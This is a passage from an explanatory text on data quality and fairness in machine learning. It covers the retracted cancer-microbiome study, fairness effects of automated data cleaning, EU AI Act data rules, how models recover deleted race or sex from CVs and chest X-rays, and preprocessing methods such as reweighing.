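Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst first adds a tiny number, such as one in a million, to every share. A microbe that is absent from every sample then gets the value ln(0.000001/g), which depends only on the rest of the sample. In a simulation with two groups of samples, g was typically 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other. The absent microbe got about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second, so its value separated the groups perfectly. The formula uses no labels or other samples, so data leakage can't explain the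 separation.

They applied the same formula to the four examples that Gihawi and colleagues had described in detail, and it produced a link with the cancer in three of them, including the shrimp virus, but not in *Mulikevirus*. In one of the three, a bacterium in lung cancer, they found that the raw counts already differed. They also object to calling the all-zero test free of information, because the grid contained normalised values, which can carry information about the whole sample.

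They are right that a predictive empty column does not prove leakage. But g varies from sample to sample, so this formula would hardly ever give 71 tumours exactly the same value, and something else in the pipeline must have done that. Gihawi and colleagues don't know where the normalisation went wrong, and Austin and Korem say that they have neither ruled out leakage nor validated the original study. As a better test, they recommend shuffling the labels before any normalisation and rerunning the entire pipeline. A sound pipeline should then do no better than guessing.

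A doctor cares less about whether the signal counts as leakage than about where it comes from. A value that summarises a whole sample is useful if the disease changes the sample, but if the hospital or sequencing depth changes it, a classifier will fail on patients from elsewhere. Sepich-Poore and colleagues themselves write that only proper experimental design can avoid this kind of bias, which would mean spreading each cancer type evenly over hospitals and centres before collecting any samples.

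### The retraction

*Nature* retracted the article on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers considered the criticism and the team's reply and confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. By then the article had 610 citations. Rob Knight, its senior author, said through a university spokesperson that the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

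According to Gihawi and colleagues, other researchers built on the tables in more than a dozen studies, including one on breast cancer survival whose model used a microbe that lives in hot deep-sea vents. One group withdrew its paper after it could not reproduce its results with an updated pipeline, as Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin explain in *Retraction Note*.

Later work has mostly contradicted the original claim. In September 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins, some of whom had taken part in the 2023 critique, published a reanalysis of 5,734 samples from the same collection. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* reports that the retracted study had found 56 times as many microbial reads as the reanalysis in half of the comparisons, and 9,000 times as many in 5% of them. The reanalysis did find microbes already known to cause or accompany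 cancer, such as the human papillomavirus. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues studied separate data from 8,908 patients in England with 22 types of cancer, and found clearly distinctive microbes only in colorectal tumours.

### What automatic repairs do to fairness

The cancer study used a specialised method on difficult data. Most developers do more routine cleaning, such as filling in blanks and trimming extreme values, and often a program does it every night without anyone checking the result. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues trained and tested 26,400 models to measure how such repairs affect fairness.

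The experiments used five datasets common in fairness research. Two contain US census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Two are about credit, and the fifth is about heart disease. The datasets range from 1,000 to about 379,000 records, and the groups compared differ in sex, race or age.

The researchers applied standard tools to find three kinds of problem:

- For missing values, they filled blanks in number columns with the column's mean, median or most common value, and blanks in category columns with the most common category or a placeholder that marks the value as missing.
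- For outliers they tried three detectors. One flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another takes the range that holds the middle half of the values and flags anything more than one and a half times its width outside it. The third, an isolation forest, looks for unusual whole rows. They replaced outlying values with the column's mean, median or most common value.
- For label errors they used a program called cleanlab, which flags records whose label looks improbable to a model trained on the rest. They then switched the label.

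They call each combination of dataset, protected attribute, model type, detector and repair a configuration. For each one, they drew up to 15,000 records and split them into training and test data. They trained one model on the unrepaired training data and one on the repaired data, and tested each on test data treated the same way, except that they never switched labels in the test data. They used 20 splits and five models per split, and counted a change as better or worse only if it passed a strict significance test.

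They measured fairness by equal opportunity, which matters most to deserving applicants, and by predictive parity, which matters more to a bank. They mostly compared groups that differ in one attribute, such as women and men. They also made what they call intersectional comparisons, for instance between Black women and white men, which leaves out Black men and white women. The table gives the share of configurations in which each measure got significantly worse or better.

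| Repair | Groups | Configurations | Equal opportunity: worse / better | Predictive parity: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | Single attribute | 108 | 37.0% / 14.8% | 22.2% / 30.6% |
| Filling missing values | Intersectional | 54 | 22.2% / 27.8% | 5.6% / 51.9% |
| Replacing outliers | Single attribute | 189 | 48.7% / 3.7% | 23.8% / 14.8% |
| Replacing outliers | Intersectional | 108 | 33.3% / 0.9% | 16.7% / 21.3% |
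| Switching suspect labels | Single attribute | 21 | 4.8% / 81.0% | 47.6% / 33.3% |
| Switching suspect labels | Intersectional | 12 | 0% / 100% | 66.7% / 33.3% |

Most developers have to fill in missing values, because many models can't process a row with a blank in it. Guha and colleagues found blanks more often in the records of the disadvantaged group in four of the six single-attribute comparisons, so the way the blanks are filled affects that group more. After the blanks were filled, equal opportunity was more than twice as likely to get worse as to get better, while predictive parity improved more often than it worsened. The two measures are known to conflict, so a developer who checks only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

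The data could not be left as it was because the models couldn't use blanks, so the "unrepaired" version dropped incomplete rows from the training data and filled the blanks in the test data with means and placeholders. The 37% is therefore based on a comparison between filling the blanks and dropping those people from the training data.

One probable reason for the harm is that filling a blank with an average makes a person look typical. If the blanks are mostly in one group's records, the strongest applicants in that group lose some of what set them apart. A placeholder at least keeps the fact that something is missing, which can be informative. In one of the census datasets, a blank occupation usually means that the question doesn't apply, for instance because the person is a child, and filling in the most common occupation would wrongly record the child as having a job. Where filling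 blanks improved fairness, placeholders were used in 27 configurations and the alternative in 22.

Replacing outliers did the most damage. It lowered accuracy in 48% of the single-attribute configurations and raised it in 22%. The worst detector, based on the middle half of the values, made fairness worse in half of its configurations, compared with a quarter for the one based on standard deviations. Guha and colleagues think it flagged many correct records. Income and wealth have a long tail of high values, so a rule of this kind flags many correct values, much like the head of security's salary in Bhadauria and colleagues' staff table.

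Switching suspect labels raised accuracy in 62% of configurations and nearly always improved equal opportunity, but it often worsened predictive parity. These rows of the table cover only 21 and 12 configurations, so the 100% is weaker evidence than it looks.

Guha and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. Across both fairness measures, their single-attribute results add up to 212 cases where fairness got worse, 108 where it got better and 316 with no significant change. But replacing outliers accounts for 137 of the 212, partly because they tried three outlier detectors and so ran more configurations. Without outlier replacement, fairness got worse in 75 cases and better in 73. The main finding is therefore mostly about outliers, and for the other two repairs the direction depends on the measure. Their abstract also says that cleaning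 is unlikely to worsen accuracy, but in the same tables accuracy falls in 109 configurations and rises in 102.

Choosing the repair carefully can help. The researchers grouped their results into 40 cases, each pairing a dataset and protected attribute with one kind of error and one fairness measure. In 37 cases at least one repair did not make fairness worse, in 23 at least one improved it, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. Developers can only find such a repair by testing for fairness, but the usual procedure picks the repair with the highest accuracy. The test itself can also be faulty, as the researchers found when a bug in the data-cleaning benchmark they had built on sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. They fixed the bug and ran the whole study twice to check that the results matched.

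The biggest limit is that nobody has a correct version of these datasets. Their publishers removed the names, so no one can check a flagged value against a bank's files. Each "repair" in this study is a program's guess, and a drop in fairness could come from a bad guess as easily as from a good one. The same problem affects the finding that outliers and label errors don't fall systematically on disadvantaged groups. That may be true, or the programs may mainly detect the kinds of error that are common in the majority's records and miss the others. Blanks are the only errors a program can't overlook, and the only kind for which the researchers found a clear difference between groups.

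### What EU law asks of the data

Nobody can show that data like these are free of errors, but Article 10 of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The Act adopted in 2024 softened "representative" to "sufficiently representative", added the qualifier "to the best extent possible" and tied the standard to the system's purpose. The reference to purpose is useful because some blanks, such as a child's occupation, don't need to be filled.

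Developers must look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They have to be especially careful when a system's outputs become its later inputs, as when police patrol where a model sends them and the arrests they make there are added to its data. The article does not name a fairness measure, so it leaves open whether a repair that improves predictive parity but worsens equal opportunity reduces or increases bias.

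To compare groups, a developer needs to know who belongs to which. EU data protection law generally forbids using certain sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The 2024 version of Article 10 made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who could use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they had to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving this exception into its own article and extending it to developers and users of other AI systems.

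That proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that became the amendment of July 2026. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 10, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

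## If race and sex are deleted from the data, can a model still find them?

The simplest way to keep race or sex out of a model is to delete the column before training. This works if nothing else in the data is related to the deleted column, which is rarely the case. Even without an obvious proxy such as a postcode, several features that are each weakly related to race or sex can predict it well when combined.

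Suppose a group makes up 200 of 1,000 people. The dataset has three other features, perhaps a language, a kind of school and a district, and 60% of the group has each one, compared with 20% of everyone else. One feature alone is a weak clue, because 120 members of the group and 160 other people have it, so someone who has it is still more likely to be outside the group. But if the features are independent of each other both inside and outside the group, about 43 members and 6 others have all three, so a person with all three has an 87% chance of belonging to the group.

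The quick way to calculate this uses odds. The odds of membership start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each feature multiplies them by 3:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, and 6.75 / (1 + 6.75) = 87%

If the analyst deletes one of the features, the odds are still 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. Many weak clues can also be as informative as a few stronger ones. Ten features that are each 1.5 times as common in the group multiply the starting odds of 0.25 by about 58, which gives a probability of 94%.

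Real features overlap, because people in one district often go to the same schools, so each extra feature usually adds less than this. If all three features were copies of one another, they would give only 43% together. Deleting one or two of them would then be even less useful, because any remaining copy would hold the same information.

Training doesn't require a lending model to infer anyone's group. But if the group's members repaid less often in the training data, counting those three features against applicants reduces the model's errors on that data. For most members, this has nearly the same effect as counting the deleted column against them.

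### Biographies without names or pronouns

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) was an early large test of deletion. The researchers collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web and trained models to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They left out the opening sentence of each biography because it stated the occupation. Software that looks for job candidates online has to do something similar. The researchers trained each model twice, once on the remaining text as written and once after deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr".

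On the full text, a model that simply counted words recognised 71% of the male surgeons as surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model found, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the data contained. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the models did at recognising women compared with men.

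Deletion shrank the gaps between men and women and left accuracy about the same. But some occupations still had very large gaps, and an occupation's gap was still strongly correlated with its share of women. For the word-counting model, the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

To measure how much information about gender remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new models to predict it from the edited text. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation would not be a clue. A word-counting model was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The words that helped the network most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". An editor could delete these too, but a large part of the vocabulary had some correlation with gender, and the researchers concluded that deleting all such words would not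 be feasible. They suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently, or may specialise in different things within an occupation. Recruiters may legitimately want to know a candidate's specialism.

The neural network started from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning. They come from a much larger body of text, and related words have similar numbers. When the researchers gave unedited biographies to the network trained on edited ones, it put more weight on "she" than the network that had seen the word in training. A developer who deletes such words from the training data therefore has to delete them from every new case too.

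The researchers compare their edits to the curtain that hides musicians from the jury at orchestra auditions. The jury can still hear the candidates' shoes, which can hint at their sex, so some orchestras also roll out a carpet.

### CVs without names

Those models had learned only from biographies and word embeddings. Recruiters now screen CVs with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models train on enormous amounts of text, from which they also learn which clubs and hobbies go with which groups. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that public-sector recruiters routinely remove names, gender and nationality from applications, and argues that language models undermine the reasoning for doing so.

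Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this in Singapore. They had a language model write 100 CVs without names for real job adverts, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, without changing the qualifications. The additions suggested that the applicant was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, and a man or a woman. One version might mention volunteering at a mosque, and another building custom PCs.

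The researchers asked language models to identify each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group. The researchers also had 18 models choose between two CVs or score them for a shortlist. On the whole, the models favoured CV versions that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its decision first did not reliably reduce the differences, and sometimes widened them.

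A model can pick up such clues from these CVs, but real CVs may contain fewer. Tan and colleagues took their clues from common stereotypes, checked that people recognised them, and put all four kinds in every version. Many real applicants list no hobbies, and a hobby such as building PCs is an unreliable clue to sex because plenty of women do it.

The Singapore team also tested which clues mattered by removing them one kind at a time. For one model, the F1 for ethnicity stayed close to its starting value of 0.972 until they removed languages, when it fell to 0.130, about what guessing would give. But they always removed languages last, after all the other clues were gone, so the drop doesn't show that deleting the languages line alone would work. *Beyond the Name* points out that this order leaves open how much the other clues would reveal by themselves. As in the worked example, a very strong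 feature was hiding the effect of the weaker ones. A CV that mentions a mosque would probably still be easy to classify if it didn't mention Malay.

*Beyond the Name* used 620 CVs to test nine models whose weights anyone can download. When the clues to an applicant's background were prominent, all the models recovered it with a perfect score of 1.000. They differed only when the clues were faint, so an employer can't use obvious examples to find the model least sensitive to such clues.

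Some clues to gender come from the software that writes the CV. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and several Qwen models write German CVs for invented applicants who differed only in name. Gender could still be inferred from the text after the researchers had removed identifying details and made the wording gender-neutral. The remaining differences must therefore have come from the models. Gender clues are harder to avoid in German than in English because many German job titles have masculine and feminine forms.

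Removing a name can also change how a model rates the rest of the CV. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with gendered names to the same CVs without names. One model rated an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Another rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either name, and a third did so only with a woman's name. So an employer can't assume that the nameless score is neutral, or that deleting names moves scores in the same direction for every model.

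### Race in chest X-rays

An editor can remove a clue such as a dance club from a CV, but wouldn't know what to remove from a chest X-ray, because radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify race from these images.

Researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from each of three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta. They included only Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or inconsistently recorded. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and a network trained on one collection did almost as well on the other two. Other networks predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96), mammograms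 (0.81) and X-rays of the hand and neck (both above 0.9).

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared an AI model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, on the same task using 480 chest X-rays. It reports that the model encoded sex, age and race beyond human levels.

The networks may have picked up ordinary average differences between groups, such as body weight or the diseases people have. Gichoya and colleagues tested several of these candidates by trying to predict race from each one without the image. They also degraded the images to see when the networks could no longer predict race.

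| What the model had to work with | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Full chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, mostly bone, evened out | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

Body mass index alone is hardly better than guessing, and even the combined candidates are far less accurate predictors than the image. The networks also did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

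It is harder to say where in the image the information sits. The networks still reached an AUROC above 0.95 on images of 160 by 160 pixels, and did better than chance even at 4 by 4. In most cases, a network trained on one ninth of the image did nearly as well as one trained on the whole image. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only the fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but the networks still predicted race well. These results fit the worked example, with very many weak clues spread over the whole image, so that removing any one region leaves plenty behind.

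The researchers conclude that making a medical model "colourblind" by removing racial information may be impossible. Their results are a little less absolute, since noise and blur lowered the AUROC for predicting race from above 0.9 to between 0.64 and 0.80. But images blurred that much may also have lost the signs of disease, and they did not measure how well a model could still diagnose patients from them.

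### How much comes from the way hospitals take the pictures?

Clues to race can also come from how an image was taken. Patients who can stand usually have their X-ray taken from behind, while those too ill to get up have it taken from the front with a portable machine. If patients of one race have bedside X-rays more often, the type of X-ray is a proxy for race. Gichoya and colleagues presumed this was not happening, because two of their collections each came from one hospital system with the same procedures for everybody. They also found that race was still predictable when all the images came from a single machine or site.

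Later work suggests that technical factors were dismissed too quickly as an explanation for how models predict race from medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical settings, such as the position from which the image is taken, contribute a great deal to the prediction of race. It also cites a finding that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey is enough to predict race, with no information about where the pixels are. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, compared images of White and Asian patients and attributes the prediction of race largely to non-biological factors.

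Settings can't explain everything, given the single-machine result. But preprocessing has the best chance of removing the part they do explain, because a hospital can standardise how it takes pictures or leave out certain views.

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried a cruder method that does not require knowing where the signal comes from. They distorted X-rays at random by rotating them up to 90 degrees, skewing them, shrinking them and applying a fisheye effect. When they trained and tested a network on distorted images, its AUROC for predicting race fell from about 0.95 to between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the group. Diagnosis suffered much less. Networks trained to detect ten conditions, such as fluid in the lungs, had an average AUROC of 0.744 on ordinary images and 0.724 on distorted ones.

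Making race much harder to predict did not make the diagnoses much more equal. Averaged over the ten conditions, the gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.055 to 0.052, a difference less than a tenth the size of the uncertainty around either number. The gap between men and women fell from 0.027 to 0.021. The paper reports that the method does not remove the disparities entirely.

### Masking, cropping and contrast

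Sutariya and Petersen tested three kinds of preprocessing that hospitals might use anyway. Lung masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Lung cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains the lungs. CLAHE adjusts the contrast separately in small tiles, which evens out brightness and brings out detail.

They trained a network to detect diseases on about 34,000 images from the Boston collection, one per patient, and repeated every experiment five times. To see how much the network had learned about race, they kept the rest of it fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race from what the network calculates about each image. In the table, "internal" means new patients from the Boston collection, and "external" means 51,627 patients from Stanford.

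| Preprocessing | Race AUROC, internal | Race AUROC, external | Diagnostic AUROC, internal | Diagnostic AUROC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

On the Boston patients, none of the changes had much effect on how well race could be predicted. On the Stanford patients, masking cut the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.566, nearly half the distance to chance, but it also cut the diagnostic AUROC from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping closed about a quarter of that gap and barely lowered the diagnostic AUROC. Adjusting the contrast had no visible effect on either.

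Masking probably does worse because some signs of disease lie at the edge of the lungs or outside them. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of loss on a third collection. A tight mask lowered performance on abnormalities such as nodules and pneumonia, and a looser mask that kept more of the surrounding chest recovered part of the loss. Sutariya and Petersen also suspect that the hard edges a mask leaves in the image contribute, since a network could learn from them.

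They recommend cropping, which on this evidence is easy to try, but the benefit appeared at only one of the two hospitals, and they do not explain why. For any method, it is hard to know whether a gain in fairness at one hospital will carry over to another. At Stanford, the average gap in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups was 0.078 without preprocessing, 0.079 with masking, 0.068 with cropping and 0.071 with CLAHE. Masking removed the most information about race but left the gap almost unchanged, while the method that removed none narrowed it slightly.

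### Why 0.64 and 0.97 measure different things

These race scores and the 2022 ones measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that race has nearly vanished from X-rays. In 2022 the researchers trained an entire network to predict race, which shows how much information about race the image contains. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease and let only the last layer learn about race, so their score shows how much a simple formula can recover from calculations that the network learned for another purpose. They also used fewer training images and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Cropping or masking can't be the reason for the difference, because the 0.639 is for images without any of the three treatments. The scores also don't show that a network trained directly on their cropped images to predict race would do badly.

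Scores from frozen networks are hard to interpret even on their own. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, ran the same kind of test on the Stanford images with several networks. The race AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.80, depending on the group, for a network trained to detect disease. It was between 0.77 and 0.79 for a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which had never processed an X-ray. An untrained network with random settings still reached 0.67 to 0.75. The disease network had therefore not learned anything special about race, because almost any detailed description of an X-ray contains enough information for a new final layer to predict it.

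### Having the information and using it

Gichoya and colleagues worry that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise a patient's race. Glocker and colleagues reply that a network's diagnoses need not depend on race, even if someone could work out race from its internal calculations.

A network can encode race without using it in its diagnosis. Suppose it reduces each X-ray to two numbers, u and v, and its disease score is u + v. Suppose also that u is usually larger than v for patients in one racial group and smaller for those in the other. An image with u = 3 and v = 1 gets the same disease score, 4, as an image with u = 1 and v = 3. But u − v is 2 for the first and −2 for the second, so anyone who calculates this difference can usually tell which group a patient belongs to.

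Real networks produce about a thousand numbers per image, too many to check by eye, so Glocker and colleagues compared the model's error rates instead. They used a single cut-off for everybody, chosen to give a false positive rate of 20% overall. Among patients in the Boston data who had a finding, the model wrongly labelled 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients as having none. Such an error can leave a sick person untreated. The researchers then redrew the test patients so that the groups were balanced in number and matched in age and in how common the condition was. The rates became 21% for Black patients and 20% for White patients, so most of the gap had come from differences between the groups of patients.

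Another gap remained after the rebalancing. In the Stanford data, the model had detected fluid around the lungs in 71% of the Black patients who had it and 77% of the White patients who had it. After the rebalancing, the figures were 72% and 78%. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model was using race, but they say their methods could miss a weak effect. They also say that errors in the labels likely contributed to the gap.

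Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models use race to make diagnoses in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They studied six general-purpose image models using about 230,000 chest X-rays from Boston. A simple formula could tell Black from White patients using the models' internal numbers, with an average AUROC of 0.83. They then subtracted the part of those numbers that such a formula could predict from race and retrained the diagnostic layer on what remained. This reduced accuracy by 0.0015. Doing the same with heart failure, which the models encoded less strongly than race, reduced accuracy by 0.018, twelve times as much. The diagnoses depended mostly on medically related features.

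The subtraction did little for fairness either, as the gap in diagnostic AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences in how common the conditions are in each group and random variation in small groups. A more flexible model could still predict race from the remaining numbers with an AUROC of 0.91, so this deletion, like the earlier ones, left information about race in the data. The result covers only simple uses of race by models that had not been retrained for a particular hospital, and retraining could change it.

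*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* ran the frozen-network test on models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, found information about age, race and sex in all of them, and argues that this encoding leads to fairness gaps. The procedure in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* can test this for a given task by measuring how strongly models encode an attribute and how unfair they are, then checking whether the two go together. Encoding and unfairness did not go together in the four versions that Sutariya and Petersen compared, but four is too few to conclude much.

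Both sides give similar practical advice. Gichoya's and Glocker's teams want developers to measure a model's performance separately for each group before hospitals rely on it, and Gichoya's team also asks that imaging datasets include patients' self-reported race where possible. A hospital that deletes race from its records can't compare performance across racial groups, but a network can still predict race from the images.

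## How do methods that rebalance or transform data for fairness work, and how well do they do?

A model can often infer a deleted column, such as race or sex, from the proxies left behind, so some researchers keep that column and use it to calculate how the rest of the dataset should change. Four such methods appear in many comparisons. Reweighing changes how much each record counts, and the disparate impact remover changes the features. Learned fair representations replace the features with new ones, and optimised preprocessing edits features and labels together.

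### Reweighing

For reweighing, the analyst calculates how common each combination of group and outcome would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and divides that by how common it really is. If s is the group, y the outcome and P a share of the records, the weight is

W(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

In the example of the hundred people, each group makes up half of the data and 40% of people have a positive outcome. If group and outcome were unrelated, positives in group A would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up 30%, so each of those records gets a weight of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

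| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, negative | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Group B, negative | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |

Each group now has 20 weighted positives and 30 weighted negatives, and nobody's record has changed. In training, a mistake about one of B's positives counts three times as much as a mistake about one of A's. The method is simple enough that Amsterdam's city government used it with a welfare-fraud model.

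Suppose the model knows only each person's group and whether they have a steady job. In both groups, 80% of the positives and 30% of the negatives have one. Without weights, 24 of the 30 people in A with steady jobs are positive (80%), but only 8 of the 20 in B (40%). If the model picks anyone with a better than even chance of being positive, it picks all 30 in A and nobody in B. With the weights, the weighted share of positives among people with steady jobs is 64% (16 out of 25) in both groups, so the model picks all of them, including the 20 in B. The number of correct decisions falls from 78 to 74.

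The weights have made the group column useless to the model. They would do the same to a postcode that revealed the group but had no other connection with the outcome, even if the developer hadn't identified it. But the model still picks 60% of A and 40% of B, because more people in A have steady jobs. So demographic parity fails, although the weighted labels satisfy it. Equalised odds holds, but only because steady jobs are equally common among the positives of both groups, and real features rarely meet that condition.

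### The disparate impact remover

The second method comes from US discrimination law, under which a selection process can be unlawful if its outcomes differ widely between groups, even if nobody intended the difference. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this into a measure that divides the less favoured group's rate of positive outcomes by the other group's. A value of 1 means demographic parity. For the hundred people, the ratio is 20% divided by 60%, or 0.33. A low ratio is not illegal in itself, because an employer can argue that the requirement is a business necessity.

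Their method changes a feature until its values have the same spread in every group. Each person keeps their rank within their own group and gets the value that belongs to that rank on a common scale:

repaired value = Q(rank within own group)

Q(u) is the median of the groups' values at rank u, which for two groups is the midpoint. Feldman and colleagues illustrate it with invented SAT scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, so the common scale has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 is two standard deviations above the male average, so he gets 625. A woman with 750 is also two standard deviations above her group's average, so she gets 625 too. The method normalises scores within each group, then converts them back into ordinary scores.

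A developer can also do a partial repair, which moves everyone part of the way. With a half repair, the man would have 562.5 and the woman 687.5, leaving half of the original gap. Partial repair exists because full repair is likely to reduce accuracy.

Feldman and colleagues' method does not change the labels, and it repairs each column separately, so combinations of columns can still predict which group a person belongs to. For example, high earners may tend to have large savings in one group and small savings in the other. After the repair, each column can have the same distribution in both groups, but income and savings together still predict the group. The method also needs values that can be ranked, so Feldman and colleagues deleted every column of unordered categories in their experiments.

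### Learned fair representations

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are imaginary people the algorithm creates. Someone might be 70% like the first prototype and 30% like the second. These shares replace the person's original features instead of repairing them column by column.

The algorithm moves the prototypes around to make a total of three penalties as small as possible:

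total = a × (parity) + b × (reconstruction) + c × (prediction)

The parity penalty grows when one group resembles a prototype more, on average, than the other does. The reconstruction penalty grows when the shares predict the original features poorly, and the prediction penalty grows when they predict the label poorly. The developer chooses a, b and c.

Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party building the representation and handing it to companies, which could then use any algorithm and still get a fair classifier (though later proofs show that no single representation suits every task). But their argument has a gap even for a single task. Suppose the representation describes each person as a mixture of two prototypes with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and both groups are on average 40% like the first. The average score is then 0.48 in both groups. If everyone in group A has exactly that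 mixture, nobody in A passes a cut-off of 0.5. If 40% of group B match the first prototype completely and the rest match the second, 40% of B pass. Fairness is guaranteed for any algorithm only if the company gets one prototype per person, drawn at random according to the shares, which loses more information than giving the company the shares themselves.

### Optimised preprocessing

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, treat the whole task as one optimisation problem. They choose a random rule that may change anyone's features and label but keeps the new dataset statistically as close as possible to the old one, within two limits.

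The first limit keeps each group's rate of positive labels near a target:

| (group's new positive rate) / (target rate) − 1 | ≤ ε

With a target of 40% and an ε of 0.25, each group's rate must be between 30% and 50%. In the hundred people, the rule could meet this limit by changing five of A's positives to negatives and five of B's negatives to positives. The overall rate would stay at 40%, but ten people would have a false outcome on record.

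The second limit caps how much the rule may change any one person's record, so that it can't, for instance, turn a very low credit score into a very high one. Without this cap, the rule could solve the problem by replacing everyone's record with a random draw from the population. This would keep the overall statistics and remove every difference between groups, but the new records would have nothing to do with the people they describe.

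The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best rule. Choosing the target is harder. Calmon and colleagues use the original overall rate, and acknowledge that this may perpetuate bias in the data. Their guarantee applies to the edited labels. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias-reduction methods, notes that it "is provided on the dataset, not the model outcome". The guarantee carries over to a model's predictions if the model closely matches the edited data and can see each person's group.

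### What the FairPrep benchmark measured

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a software framework that runs all four methods on the same datasets. The paper reports results for Adult (a US census dataset for predicting income), COMPAS, and a German credit dataset. The table gives the disparate impact, which is the ratio used in the 80% rule, and the number of positive labels after each treatment.

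| | Adult: ratio | Adult: positives | COMPAS: ratio | COMPAS: positives | German: ratio | German: positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.360 | 11,687 | 0.788 | 2,795 | 0.897 | 700 |
| Reweighing | 1.000 | 11,687 | 1.000 | 2,795 | 1.000 | 700 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.360 | 11,687 | 0.788 | 2,795 | 0.897 | 700 |
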